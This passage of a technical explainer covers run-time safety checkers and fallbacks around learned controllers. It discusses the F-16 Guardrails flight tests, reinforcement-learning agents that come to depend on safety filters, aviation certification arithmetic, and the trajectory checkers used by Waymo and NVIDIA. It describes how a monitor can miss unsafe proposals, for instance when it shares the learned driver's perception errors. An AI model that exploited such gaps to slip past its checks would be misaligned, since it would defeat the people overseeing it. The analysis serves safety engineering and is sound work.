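4. **Implicit safe set.** It finds the smallest value of *h* along the simulated path, and checks how far inside the backup safe set the path ends. The lower of these two numbers is the margin, *h*ᵢ. The states with *h*ᵢ ≥ 0 form the implicit safe set, "implicit" because nobody ever writes down its boundary.
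5. **Blend.** The command sent to the aircraft is

*u* = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, with λ = exp(−β · max(0, *h*ᵢ))

The constant β sets how close to the edge of the safe set the backup starts to take over. The value of λ rises from almost 0 far inside the set, where the pilot flies normally, to 1 at the edge, where the backup has full control.

The implicit safe set can be much smaller than the permitted area. An aircraft in a level turn follows a circle of radius *V*²/(*g* tan φ), where *V* is its speed, *g* the acceleration of gravity and φ its bank angle. At 200 m/s and a 60-degree bank, the radius is about 2.4 km. If the aircraft is heading straight for a geofence, a virtual boundary around its permitted airspace, it must start this turn at least 2.4 km away to avoid crossing it. An aircraft 1 km from the geofence on the same heading is still in permitted airspace but outside the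 implicit safe set.

As an illustration of the blend, suppose an aircraft is flying level 100 feet below its ceiling and β is 0.01 per foot. The backup would hold the present altitude, so it asks for 1 g and the margin is 100 feet. The pilot pulls back hard and asks for 4 g:

- λ = exp(−0.01 × 100) = exp(−1) ≈ 0.37
- command = 0.63 × 4 + 0.37 × 1 ≈ 2.9 g

The aircraft begins to climb. The simulated maneuver now has to stop the climb first, so it peaks closer to the ceiling and the margin shrinks. If the two requests stayed the same, the command would change as follows:

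| Margin | λ | Blended command | Command with a hard switch at zero margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ft | 0.02 | 3.9 g | 4 g |
| 200 ft | 0.14 | 3.6 g | 4 g |
| 100 ft | 0.37 | 2.9 g | 4 g |
| 50 ft | 0.61 | 2.2 g | 4 g |
| 0 ft | 1 | 1 g | 1 g |

Mixing two safe commands does not always give a safe one. A driver can steer left or right around a tree, but the average of the two leads into it. The proof for Guardrails requires only that the blend vary smoothly and become the pure backup command at the edge of the safe set. There the aircraft moves as it would under the backup, which never leaves the set, so by Nagumo's theorem the blend never leaves it either. The proof treats time as continuous, so a real computer needs some extra margin for what happens between updates.

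### Blending, switching and quadratic programs

If the system switches abruptly between the pilot's commands and the backup maneuver, a pilot who keeps pushing toward the safety limit gets chatter, alternating between full control and none. Blending the two resists the pilot more strongly as the aircraft nears the limit, and leaves the pilot some influence almost until the aircraft reaches it.

Like blending, a quadratic-program filter is smooth, but it needs the gradient of the margin, whereas blending needs only its value. The gradient is how much the margin would change if each state variable changed slightly. When the margin comes from a simulation, the computer has to track how each small change affects the whole simulated path, and Singletary and colleagues report that this scales poorly to aircraft models.

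The drawback of blending is that it alters commands that were already safe, because λ depends on the aircraft's position and motion but not on the pilot's command. A pilot at the ceiling who commands a descent will at first get only part of it, whereas a quadratic program would leave the command unchanged. This effect was brief in the flight tests, since λ quickly fell to zero when the pilot pitched down from the ceiling.

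### The flight tests

The team made five flights from Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024, covering 14 test points. They believe these were the first flights of a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft with a controller based on barrier functions. A human pilot supplied the commands in every test, and no learned system took part, although an AI pilot can fly the VISTA.

The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through the 22,700-foot ceiling, then to descend through the 18,700-foot floor. The aircraft stayed between the two, and λ stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot always kept some control.

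In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary, and Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then commanded hard rolls towards the fence for about 25 seconds, but these had little effect because λ was close to 1.

The last tests combined the geofence, the altitude limits and a limit on load factor, the number of g the aircraft pulls. In one, Guardrails gradually banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to keep it out of the restricted airspace. Holding altitude at that angle takes 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, nearly all of the 4 g allowed. The pilot turned away, then rolled to 75 degrees in the other direction and flew at the geofence again with the nose down, reaching the lower altitude limit at the same time. Guardrails allowed the pull-up but capped the command at 4 g. In another test, the pilot repeated such approaches for ten minutes.

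Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, but 14 is far too few to estimate the rate of rare failures. The aircraft never crossed an altitude limit or a geofence, though its measured load factor exceeded the limit several times by fractions of a g.

These overshoots came from the way Guardrails models the aircraft's actuators, which move its control surfaces. The load factor lags behind the command, and in the model it changes at a rate proportional to its distance from the command. A 4 g command therefore brings the modeled load factor closer and closer to 4 g but never past it, so the team enforced this limit by capping the command, without a backup trajectory or blending. The real actuators respond in a more complicated way and carry the load factor slightly past the command. A lower cap would fix this, as would a better actuator model combined with a limit on the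 load factor itself.

The model makes other simplifications:

- The aircraft is a single point with mass.
- It always flies exactly where its nose points, with no angle of attack or sideslip.
- Roll rate has the same simple lag as load factor.
- Gravity and load factor are the only sources of acceleration.
- There is no wind.
- The equation for airspeed is left out, because Guardrails does not control speed.

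Engineers often design controllers with models this simple, and Singletary and colleagues cite theory and robot experiments in which safety carried over from the model to the full machine. But the proof itself applies to the model rather than the real aircraft, and it covers only the limits that the designers specified. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The controller enforced no limits on speed, pitch or angle of attack, and the team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

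Near the floor, the aircraft bounced gently for up to 50 seconds while the pilot kept pushing. Each push reduced the margin, so the backup gained influence and lifted the aircraft. The pilot then regained influence and pushed again. Giving the backup more influence would have damped this motion, but the team prioritized the pilot's authority. Guardrails also began to act further from the floor than necessary.

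### What a neural network in the cockpit would change

As with the Simplex architecture, the proof for Guardrails would hardly change if a neural network replaced the pilot. The flight tests would be weaker evidence for such a system, because a test pilot tried only a few kinds of attack, chosen in advance. A network trained to get the most out of the aircraft might spend far more time at the limits, where errors in the model matter most.

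In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analyzed the hazards of a hypothetical flight test, called Have Leash, before anyone built the system. In the test, a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a human-piloted leader, while a quadratic-program filter keeps the two aircraft apart and inside a geofence. The researchers started from the losses to avoid, such as a death or a damaged aircraft, and listed the hazards that could lead to them. They then checked whether each command in the system could lead to harm if it came at the wrong time, lasted too long or did not come at all.

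The analysis describes three safety layers around the network. The first is the filter. The second is a monitor on the test aircraft that disconnects experimental software if values such as the angle of attack leave a restricted range. The third is a safety pilot, who watches everything and can take over at any time. The layers must be compatible. If the filter avoids a collision by turning too sharply for the monitor's limits, the monitor will disconnect the filter mid-maneuver.

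More layers of protection do not help much when the same fault affects several of them. The analysis lists 14 scenarios that could cause hazards, and several involve lost information. For example, if satellite positioning fails, the network may steer the aircraft towards the leader while the filter uses the same wrong position and calculates that the distance is safe. The safety pilot can still look out of the window, which is one reason to fly only in daylight and clear weather, but the listed scenarios also include a pilot being distracted by the network's behaviour.

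A network also has to learn habits that human pilots already have. The wingman should not linger in the leader's jet wash and should close the last few hundred feet at less than 10 feet per second. The filter does not enforce these rules because brief lapses may be harmless. Engineers would instead train the network to follow them.

### Training behind a filter

Such a network would probably be trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Engineers can leave the safety filter on during training, which protects any real machine involved. However, the network may then come to depend on the filter, much as a driver might stop braking in a car that always brakes by itself.

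Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues tested this with 880 trained networks, or agents, in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). Each agent either balanced a pendulum or docked a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions, with the filter on and with it off. An agent that did much worse with the filter off had become dependent on it. The results below are for one training algorithm and a switching filter that simulates its backup controller. "Penalty" means the agent lost a little reward whenever the filter intervened.

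| Task | Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No penalty | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Penalty | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No penalty | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Penalty | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No penalty | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Penalty | 89% | 92% |

Agents sometimes become dependent, and a penalty makes this less likely. Agents trained the same way also differed depending on the random numbers used in training.

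Success rates can hide an agent's dependence on a safety filter. Agents trained with a filter that used a precomputed safe set, but without a penalty, docked in two dimensions 85% of the time with the filter on and 83% with it off. But with the filter off, they broke a safety limit in about 155 of the 230 time steps in an average run, while agents trained with the penalty did so in about one step in 565. The filter was not the only cause, since agents trained with neither filter nor penalty also broke the limits about half the time. Without a penalty, the reward gives an agent no signal that its proposal was unsafe.

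Recording the filter's corrected action in the training data, instead of the agent's own proposal, was a plausible remedy that backfired. With this change, the 2D docking agents in the same setup never docked. Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results by training without a filter and penalizing safety violations. If the machine has to stay safe while it learns, they recommend using a filter and penalizing the agent when the filter intervenes.

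*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable to training behind a filter. It proves that such training does not reduce final performance, even without a penalty, if the filter is "perfect" and stays on afterwards. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set. Every safe action therefore remains available, and the filter replaces each unsafe action with a safe one that the agent could have chosen anyway. As a result, the best behaviour behind the filter is also the best safe behaviour overall. Guardrails does not meet this condition, because it alters safe commands and starts to act well before the limit.

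Other work suggests that agents can adapt to the filter they train with. A simulated drifting car in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning and Control* (2025) needed fewer corrections as training went on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes agents that learn to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid needless overrides. *FAITH* (2026) also trains agents through the filter, with no safety term in the task reward. The filters in both 2026 designs are learned, so they lack the proof that a verified controller would have.

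These findings are compatible with the docking results, because the theorem and the two 2026 designs assume that the filter stays on, while dependence on the filter shows only when it is off. Which case matters depends on the machine. Auto GCAS shuts itself down when a subsystem it needs has failed, and the human pilot can carry on without it. A learned pilot that depended on its filter would lose it when the subsystem failed, and would then fly towards limits it had never learned to avoid. The Have Leash plan includes flights with networks trained with the filter and networks trained without it, but the filter stays on in all of them. A test for dependence would also have to switch the filter off, which is much safer to do in a simulator.

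## Aviation certification: how much assurance the advisor still needs

A test flight with a safety pilot on board needs far less evidence than routine service, for which an aviation authority must certify the aircraft. For certification, engineers rate each function by the worst outcome its failure could cause, from level A (a catastrophe) down to level E (no effect on safety). The level determines how rigorously they must develop and check the function's components. A neural network that steers an aircraft could need level A, but nobody can trace its weights to written requirements as that level demands. One response is to certify the checker and the fallback and require little evidence about the network. Another is to develop new kinds of evidence about the network itself.

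### What ASTM requires

The standards organization ASTM International took the first approach in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which it developed mainly for unmanned aircraft. The advisor can be any component without accepted assurance evidence, such as a machine-learned autopilot or a part from the car industry. It can also be a person, such as the pilot in the standard's ground collision avoidance example.

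Everything around the advisor needs assurance:

- An input manager tests incoming data before the other parts use it. A compass heading might arrive as a 32-bit number, for example, although only values from 0 to 360 make sense.
- The checker must detect behavior that would take the aircraft out of its safe state, and must select exactly one source of commands at any time.
- The fallback must accept only tested data, be ready whenever the checker selects it, and keep the aircraft within its limits.
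- Designers must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains that if the advisor's function calls for level A assurance, the components that bound it need level A too. The standard therefore shifts this requirement from the advisor to simpler components without lowering it.

Designers must also work out where the protection applies. They list the conditions in which at least one fallback works and those in which at least one monitor works. They may use the system only in conditions on both lists. Suppose a drone can hover safely in winds up to 20 knots and land safely in winds up to 30, while its monitor needs satellite positioning. The drone may then fly in winds up to 30 knots, but only with satellite reception.

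The standard is much more lenient about the advisor. ASTM uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the standard only makes recommendations about the advisor's quality. It says designers should test that the advisor performs as intended and should not use run-time assurance to make up for poor design. In return, they can improve the advisor after certification with few changes to the approval. Nagarajan and colleagues note that the advisor need not be a complete black box, and that assurance work already done on it can earn partial credit.

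### The argument in numbers

The case for asking little of the advisor is that its errors cause accidents only when the checker misses them:

accident rate = rate of unsafe proposals × share that the checker misses

Suppose the target is at most one accident per billion flight hours and the advisor makes one unsafe proposal per 100 hours. That is 10 million unsafe proposals in a billion hours, so the checker may miss at most one in 10 million. A better advisor relaxes this requirement. If it makes one unsafe proposal per 10,000 hours, the checker may miss one in 100,000.

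The fallback has to meet the same standard, because safety depends on it whenever the checker rejects a proposal. If the fallback fails once in 100,000 uses, an advisor that triggers it every 100 hours will cause an accident every 10 million hours, which is 100 times the target rate. A less reliable advisor therefore needs a more reliable fallback, even when the checker is perfect.

A sensor shared by the advisor and the checker can make all these figures irrelevant. Suppose a sensor fault occurs once per 100,000 hours, leads the advisor to make an unsafe proposal and prevents the checker from detecting the danger. If every fault causes an accident, the accident rate is 10,000 times the target. If only one fault in 100 does, the rate is still 100 times the target, and better checking logic will not reduce it.

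A second sensor helps if it fails independently. Two sensors that each fail once per 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once per 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 100 affects both, perhaps because of ice, they fail together once per 10 million hours, which is again 100 times too often. Shared failures like these make the input manager important. F3269 suggests comparing different kinds of measurement and checking them against known models of behavior.

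### Why two failure rates do not simply multiply

The formula above uses the share of *this advisor's* unsafe proposals that the checker misses. That share may be much higher than the checker's average error rate across all situations, because the advisor and checker often fail in the same situations.

Suppose the advisor and the checker each fail in 1% of situations. Multiplying the two rates predicts a joint failure in one situation out of 10,000. Now suppose that all the failures occur in fog, which accounts for 2% of situations, and that each component independently fails half the time there. The joint failure rate is then 2% × ½ × ½ = 0.5%, or one in 200, which is 50 times the prediction. In general, the joint rate is the product of the two rates plus the covariance of the two failure probabilities across situations. The covariance is positive when both components tend to fail in the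 same situations.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby (2012) found a case in which multiplication is legitimate, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. A channel is perfect if it will never fail in service. Nobody expects this of a large neural network, but a short, verified program might achieve it. Engineers can express their remaining doubt as a probability that the program is imperfect. Then:

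probability that both fail ≤ probability that the advisor fails × probability that the checker is imperfect

Fog makes a fallible checker more likely to fail, but it doesn't affect whether the checker is perfect, which is a fixed property of the program. The result is an upper limit because it assumes an imperfect checker misses every unsafe proposal.

This reasoning is less generous to the advisor than the first calculation suggests. Suppose engineers are 99.9% sure that the checker is perfect, which is a strong claim. With one unsafe proposal per 100 hours, the limit is one accident per 100,000 hours, 10,000 times the target. They could meet the target in several ways:

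| Unsafe proposals by the advisor | Doubt about the checker | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 hours | 1 in 10 million | None |
| 1 per million hours | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| 1 per 100 hours | 1 in 1,000 | Even an imperfect checker would miss at most 1 in 10,000 of this advisor's unsafe proposals |

The first row is hardly credible, because the doubt has to cover mistakes in the requirements as well as in the code. The other two rows require evidence about the advisor, either how often it errs or what kinds of errors it makes.

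The engineers' doubts about the two components can be correlated, because a team that built both may have misunderstood a requirement and got both wrong. Littlewood and Rushby let the assessor add a separate allowance for such mistakes. Shared sensor faults, which even a perfect checker cannot catch, also need their own term.

### What testing can show

The F-16 flights of Guardrails succeeded at all 14 test points. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 14 successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)¹⁴, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.19. The flights therefore rule out only failure rates above about 19%, at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the trials were independent and resembled normal use.

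For small failure rates, the number of trials needed is about 3/*p*, provided that none fails:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 | 299 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |
| Fewer than 1 per billion hours | About 3 billion hours |

A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to complete 3 billion hours. Testing the checker separately saves no flight time if engineers wait for the advisor to make unsafe proposals in flight, because an advisor that makes one every 100 hours would also take 3 billion hours to make 30 million.

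In a simulator, engineers can feed unsafe proposals directly to the checker. At a millisecond each, 30 million proposals take a little over eight hours. But the results apply only if the simulated proposals resemble the advisor's real mistakes, which retraining may change. If the checker has only been tested, updating the advisor without reassessing the checker is therefore harder to justify than F3269 suggests.

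### Machine-checked proofs

A proof avoids this problem by covering every proposal that the advisor could make. At NASA's Langley Research Center, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, described the Simplex architecture in a formal language and proved a general theorem about it with software that checks each step. To apply the theorem, designers define a safety property, a switching test that must hold for the advisor to keep control, and a handover condition from which the fallback can take over. They then prove three things:

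1. The machine starts in a safe state that satisfies the switching test or the handover condition.
2. While the advisor is in control, the machine stays safe between checks, and whenever the switching test fails, the handover condition holds.
3. From any state that satisfies the handover condition, the fallback keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.

Slagel and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that starts at rest and must stop before a wall. Suppose it has 100 m of room and can both accelerate and brake at 5 m/s². The proof requires a check at least every √(100/5) ≈ 4.5 seconds. In that time the vehicle could reach 22.4 m/s and cover 50 m, and braking would take the other 50 m. They discovered the timing requirement while trying to complete the proof.

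The example also shows that a correct proof can rest on an unrealistic model. In the braking equations, deceleration continues past zero speed, so a vehicle that brakes long enough starts to roll backwards. This does not affect the proof about the wall ahead, but it would matter if someone were standing behind the vehicle.

Slagel, White and colleagues applied the method to drones in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. In one example, a black-box controller flies a drone inside a circular zone. When the drone leaves the zone, the fallback turns it around and flies it back to the center. To contain the drone, the warning ring around the zone must be as wide as the distance the drone covers between checks plus twice its turning radius. A drone flying at 20 m/s, with a check every half second and a turning radius of 40 m, needs a ring 10 + 80 = 90 m wide.

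The equations leave out wind. At that speed and radius, a half-turn takes about 6.3 seconds, during which a 5 m/s wind would carry the drone about 31 m. The theorem would still be true, but it would not describe how the drone moves in wind. Designers have to supply accurate equations of motion, real limits on what the advisor can command, good enough sensors, and code that matches the model. Slagel and colleagues state that they do not address the many difficulties of deploying such a system in industry. A machine-checked proof can remove most of the doubt about the checker's logic, but the doubts about the equations, limits, sensors, and code are probably too large to allow a claim of one in 10 million.

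### Evidence about the learned component

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence about the network itself. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, sets objectives for "learning assurance". These cover whether the data are correct and representative of the operational domain, how engineers train the network, and how well it generalizes to inputs outside the training data. The resulting system should pose no more risk than an equivalent conventional one.

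| | ASTM F3269 | EASA concept paper, Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | No required level of assurance; good design recommended | Learning assurance, adjusted to the risk |
| Checker and fallback | Assurance at the level the advisor's function would need | Existing processes for conventional software; learning assurance for any learned part |
| Whole system | Use only where a monitor and a fallback both work | Safety assessment that covers inputs outside the domain, sources of uncertainty and the independence of components |

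EASA also limits how critical a learned component can be. At first, it will accept only learned components that contain no level A or B items, and it does not let designers lower the level of items inside them. Existing practice allows two independent components that guard against the same catastrophe to have different levels, such as A and C. EASA's wording appears to allow a level C advisor behind a level A checker, but the advisor would still need the evidence required for level C.

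That evidence can be hard to produce. Objective LM-04 asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the network performs on new inputs than in training. A standard result in learning theory puts this gap, with 95% confidence, at no more than

√((*B* ln 2 + ln 20) / 2*n*)

where *B* is the number of bits needed to store the network and *n* is the number of random training samples. Each of the German Aerospace Center's horizontal collision avoidance networks takes up about 675,000 bits, and its grid has 53,792 points. If those points were random samples, the limit would be about 2.1, or 210 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, this is useless. EASA acknowledges that such limits are usually too loose for large networks.

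Christensen and colleagues argue that safety nets, which store a correction for every grid point the network gets wrong, replace the statistical estimate with an exact result. They match the method to EASA's objectives, three of which they consider especially significant:

- **LM-04, generalization.** No errors remain on the grid, so there is no gap to estimate.
- **LM-10, checking the trained network against its requirements.** The table serves as the requirements, and the comparison covers all of it.
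- **IMP-11, checking the version that will run on the aircraft.** The same comparison applies if engineers run it on that version.

This mapping is the researchers' own proposal, not a ruling by EASA, and it covers only the grid points. It also uses the whole table as both training and test data. Machine learning normally keeps the two separate, but using the same data for both is reasonable here because the network only has to memorize the table.

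The argument depends very little on how well the network has learned. Christensen and colleagues note that even their worst network would meet the objectives, though with a longer list of corrections. In effect, they meet the requirements for the learned component by putting a complete checker around it, much as ASTM would. A network that reads runway signs from camera images has no table of correct answers to check it against, so its developers must rely on data, testing and monitoring. Researchers have shown that one such network can fit conventional certification processes at level C.

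### Where the rules stand

ASTM lists the 2021 edition of F3269 as active, but European guidance is still changing. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for a ten-week consultation that ended on 12 August 2026. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a human may supervise remotely or be absent. It also splits the generalization objective into an estimate before the final evaluation and a check afterwards. Christensen and colleagues expect safety nets to satisfy only the check. Issue 02 remains the published version until EASA adopts a final text.

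Both issues are guidance, and binding rules must come through a separate process. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA began with a general proposal on trustworthy AI and planned a second in 2026 to apply it to each area of aviation.

The aviation industry's own standard is late. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing it together as ARP6983 (formerly AS6983) and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A companion report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

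## Driverless cars: a learned driver whose trajectories are checked

Learned drivers already steer cars on public roads, while aviation's standard on machine learning is still pending. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, operates in 15 US cities, and its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human at the wheel. The advisor in these cars proposes a trajectory, which is the positions and speeds the car should follow over the next few seconds. A trajectory is easier to check than a single steering command because it specifies where the car would go.

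### Waymo's validation layer

In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described an "independent onboard validation layer" that checks every trajectory the learned driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

This layer sounds like the checker in a Simplex design, but Waymo calls it "AI-based" and lists reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI among its techniques. Even if the limits are exact, a learned component can misjudge whether a trajectory breaks them. Waymo has published neither a proof nor a measured error rate for the layer, so the public evidence does not support calling it a formally verified checker.

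Waymo's earlier *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes what surrounds the layer in more detail. One network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It produces a list of objects and their properties, along with numerical representations that people cannot read. A second network, the decoder, uses these to predict what other road users will do, generate trajectories, and produce "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo trains the whole chain together, but keeps the readable list partly so the car can check trajectories against it.

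Neither account covers what the car does after the layer refuses a trajectory, how often that happens, or how long a check takes.

### NVIDIA's dual stack

The chip maker NVIDIA sells driving software to carmakers. The first car to get it is the Mercedes-Benz CLA, and NVIDIA planned the US launch for 2026. The Mercedes version is a level 2 system, so a human driver has to supervise it. It contains two stacks, each a complete chain of software from sensor data to driving plan. The end-to-end stack does the core driving, using a learned model that turns sensor data directly into a plan. The classical stack runs in parallel and divides the work into perception, prediction and planning.

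A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows sensor data entering both the end-to-end stack and the classical stack. The car's controls then receive either a "validated" plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan. This is the switching form of Simplex, with the classical stack apparently supplying the fallback.

Robohorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a second-hand report of a demonstration, instead describes a car that compares the two stacks' paths and picks the safest and most comfortable one, which is usually the AI's. A bad learned plan then only has to rank above the classical plan, whereas under switching it has to pass a test. The ranking itself therefore needs verifying, including the weight it gives to comfort.

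NVIDIA calls the classical stack "safety-certified", but none of the certificates in its brief covers that stack. The inspection company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's development process and its DriveOS operating system to the highest level of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. Following such standards makes some kinds of software fault less likely, but does not establish what share of bad trajectories the guardrails catch.

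NVIDIA has been much more open about the advisor. It has released the weights of Alpamayo 1, from the family of models that runs on the end-to-end stack, along with a simulator and over 1,700 hours of driving data. Outsiders can therefore study the model's mistakes but not the checker's, because NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" without describing them.

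| | Waymo | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Learned driver with some readable intermediate outputs | End-to-end model |
| Checker | Separate validation layer, at least partly learned | Guardrails around the end-to-end plan; method unpublished |
| Fallback | Unpublished | A fallback plan, apparently from the classical stack |
| Human backup | Remote assistance | A driver, in the level 2 version |
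| Main public evidence | Outline of the design; crash record | Outline of the design; certificates for process and operating system; open model weights |
| Missing for both | Rate of refusals, share of hazards missed, any proof about the checker | The same |

### Checking a trajectory by rule

Neither company gives the formulas behind its checks in these accounts, but Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a well-known public model, shows how such a check can work. Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed RSS as an interpretable mathematical model of safe driving (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*). The simplest RSS rule sets the gap a car must keep behind another car in the same lane.

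The rule supposes that the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes some time to respond, and at worst it spends that time accelerating. It then brakes, but only moderately. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that without a response time no real car could follow the rule, and that the car's behaviour during this time is arbitrary. That suits a learned driver, because the proof does not depend on what the driver does before the brakes come on. The minimum gap is

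*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

where *v* is the car's own speed, *u* the lead car's speed, ρ the response time, *a* the car's greatest acceleration, *b* the braking it can count on, and *B* the lead car's hardest braking. If the result is negative, the formula requires no gap.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s²:

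- distance covered while responding: 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m
- speed when braking starts: 20 + 2 × 0.5 = 21 m/s
- distance to stop from there: 21²/(2 × 4) ≈ 55.1 m
- distance the lead car needs to stop: 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m
- minimum gap: 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m

The checker applies the formula at each point along a proposed trajectory. Suppose the gap is 42 m, which is enough, and the learned driver proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second. If the lead car keeps its speed, the driverless car will then be doing 22 m/s with a gap of 41 m. At that speed the formula requires 52.4 m, so the checker rejects the trajectory. If the gap is already too short, RSS prescribes a "proper response", which here is to brake at 4 m/s² or more.

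A slow checker lengthens the response time, and the formula puts a price on the delay. With a response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s, the minimum gap rises from 40.4 m to 56.5 m. *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) expresses the required distance as a quadratic function of computing time. For the numbers above, it is

*d* = 25 + 30ρ + 1.5ρ²

Even an instant response would need a gap of 25 m, and each extra tenth of a second adds about 3 m. Longer gaps reduce the traffic a road can carry. If cars are 5 m long and keep exactly the minimum gap, a lane carries about 1,590 cars an hour with the faster response and 1,170 with the slower one. Since ρ has to cover the slowest case, reducing the checker's average time would not shorten the gap.

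*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that cars following the distance rule and its proper response do not collide, whether they drive in the same direction or approach each other in one lane. Like the proof about the cart, this one holds only if the brakes work as well as the model assumes.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the formula can also fail if the rear car has better brakes. The formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, and they may collide before then. If the braking figures in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at 4 m/s², the formula requires no gap because the rear car stops in a much shorter distance. But the rear car gains 0.75 m on the lead car while responding and another 1.1 m before its stronger brakes bring the speeds level, so it needs a gap of nearly 1.9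 m. Engineers have to add a term for this case or assume that the lead car can always brake at least as hard as the rear car.

According to *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022), RSS aims to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident, not that it will never be involved in one. A car that follows every rule can still be hit from behind while waiting at a red light.

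### Hints from a slower model

Distance rules do not help a car interpret a police officer's gestures. Waymo uses a vision-language model for this, a model related to chat assistants that takes images as well as text. The company trained it with Google's Gemini and adapted it to driving. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, the model can still signal that the car should take another route or turn around.

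Waymo says that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness. Its vision-language model therefore sends "hints" to a faster system, which does the driving and is itself an advisor. The hints are useful only if they arrive in time.

How long the faster system can wait for a hint depends strongly on speed. Suppose the burning vehicle comes into view 150 m ahead and the car can brake at 4 m/s². At 20 m/s the car needs 50 m to stop, so it can travel 100 m before braking, which leaves 5 seconds for the hint to arrive. At 30 m/s it needs 112.5 m to stop, which leaves only 1.25 seconds. If the hint can't be relied on to arrive in that time, the car has to slow down as soon as something looks odd, and will sometimes do so unnecessarily.

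Hints also go out of date. If a hint takes 2 seconds to produce, a car at 30 m/s has moved 60 m by the time it arrives, so the interface needs to specify when the model captured the scene and how long the hint stays valid. A recall in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge how long a human instruction stays valid. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer directing traffic before something blocked its view of the officer. An instruction to wait has to stay in force after the car loses sight of the person who gave it. Waymo has not said whether the vision-language model played a part.

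A wrong hint is more dangerous if it grants permission than if it urges caution. If the model wrongly reports a fire, the car loses time on a detour, which the checker can still test. But if the model wrongly reports that an officer is waving the car through a red light, the checker must either refuse and leave the car stranded at the junction, or suspend a traffic rule because of a learned judgement it cannot verify. Waymo has not published which of its rules, if any, a hint can relax.

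### When the checker shares the driver's perception

The distance formula uses the gap and the lead car's speed, and the checker has to get both from perception. If perception misses a truck altogether, the learned driver plans a path through it and the checker has nothing to compare the path with. Smaller errors matter too. If a truck has stopped in the lane but perception reports that it is moving at 20 m/s, the checker will accept a gap of 41 m, although the formula requires 65.4 m for a stationary truck. This is a common-cause failure, since the learned driver plans with the same wrong speed.

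Waymo's checker is probably somewhat exposed to this problem, because the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. The validation layer may have other inputs that Waymo has not described. During development, Waymo uses a learned "Critic" to find bad driving, and warns that without a good one the driver risks "grading its own homework". But it builds the driver, the critic and the simulator from the same foundation model, so a blind spot in that model could affect all three.

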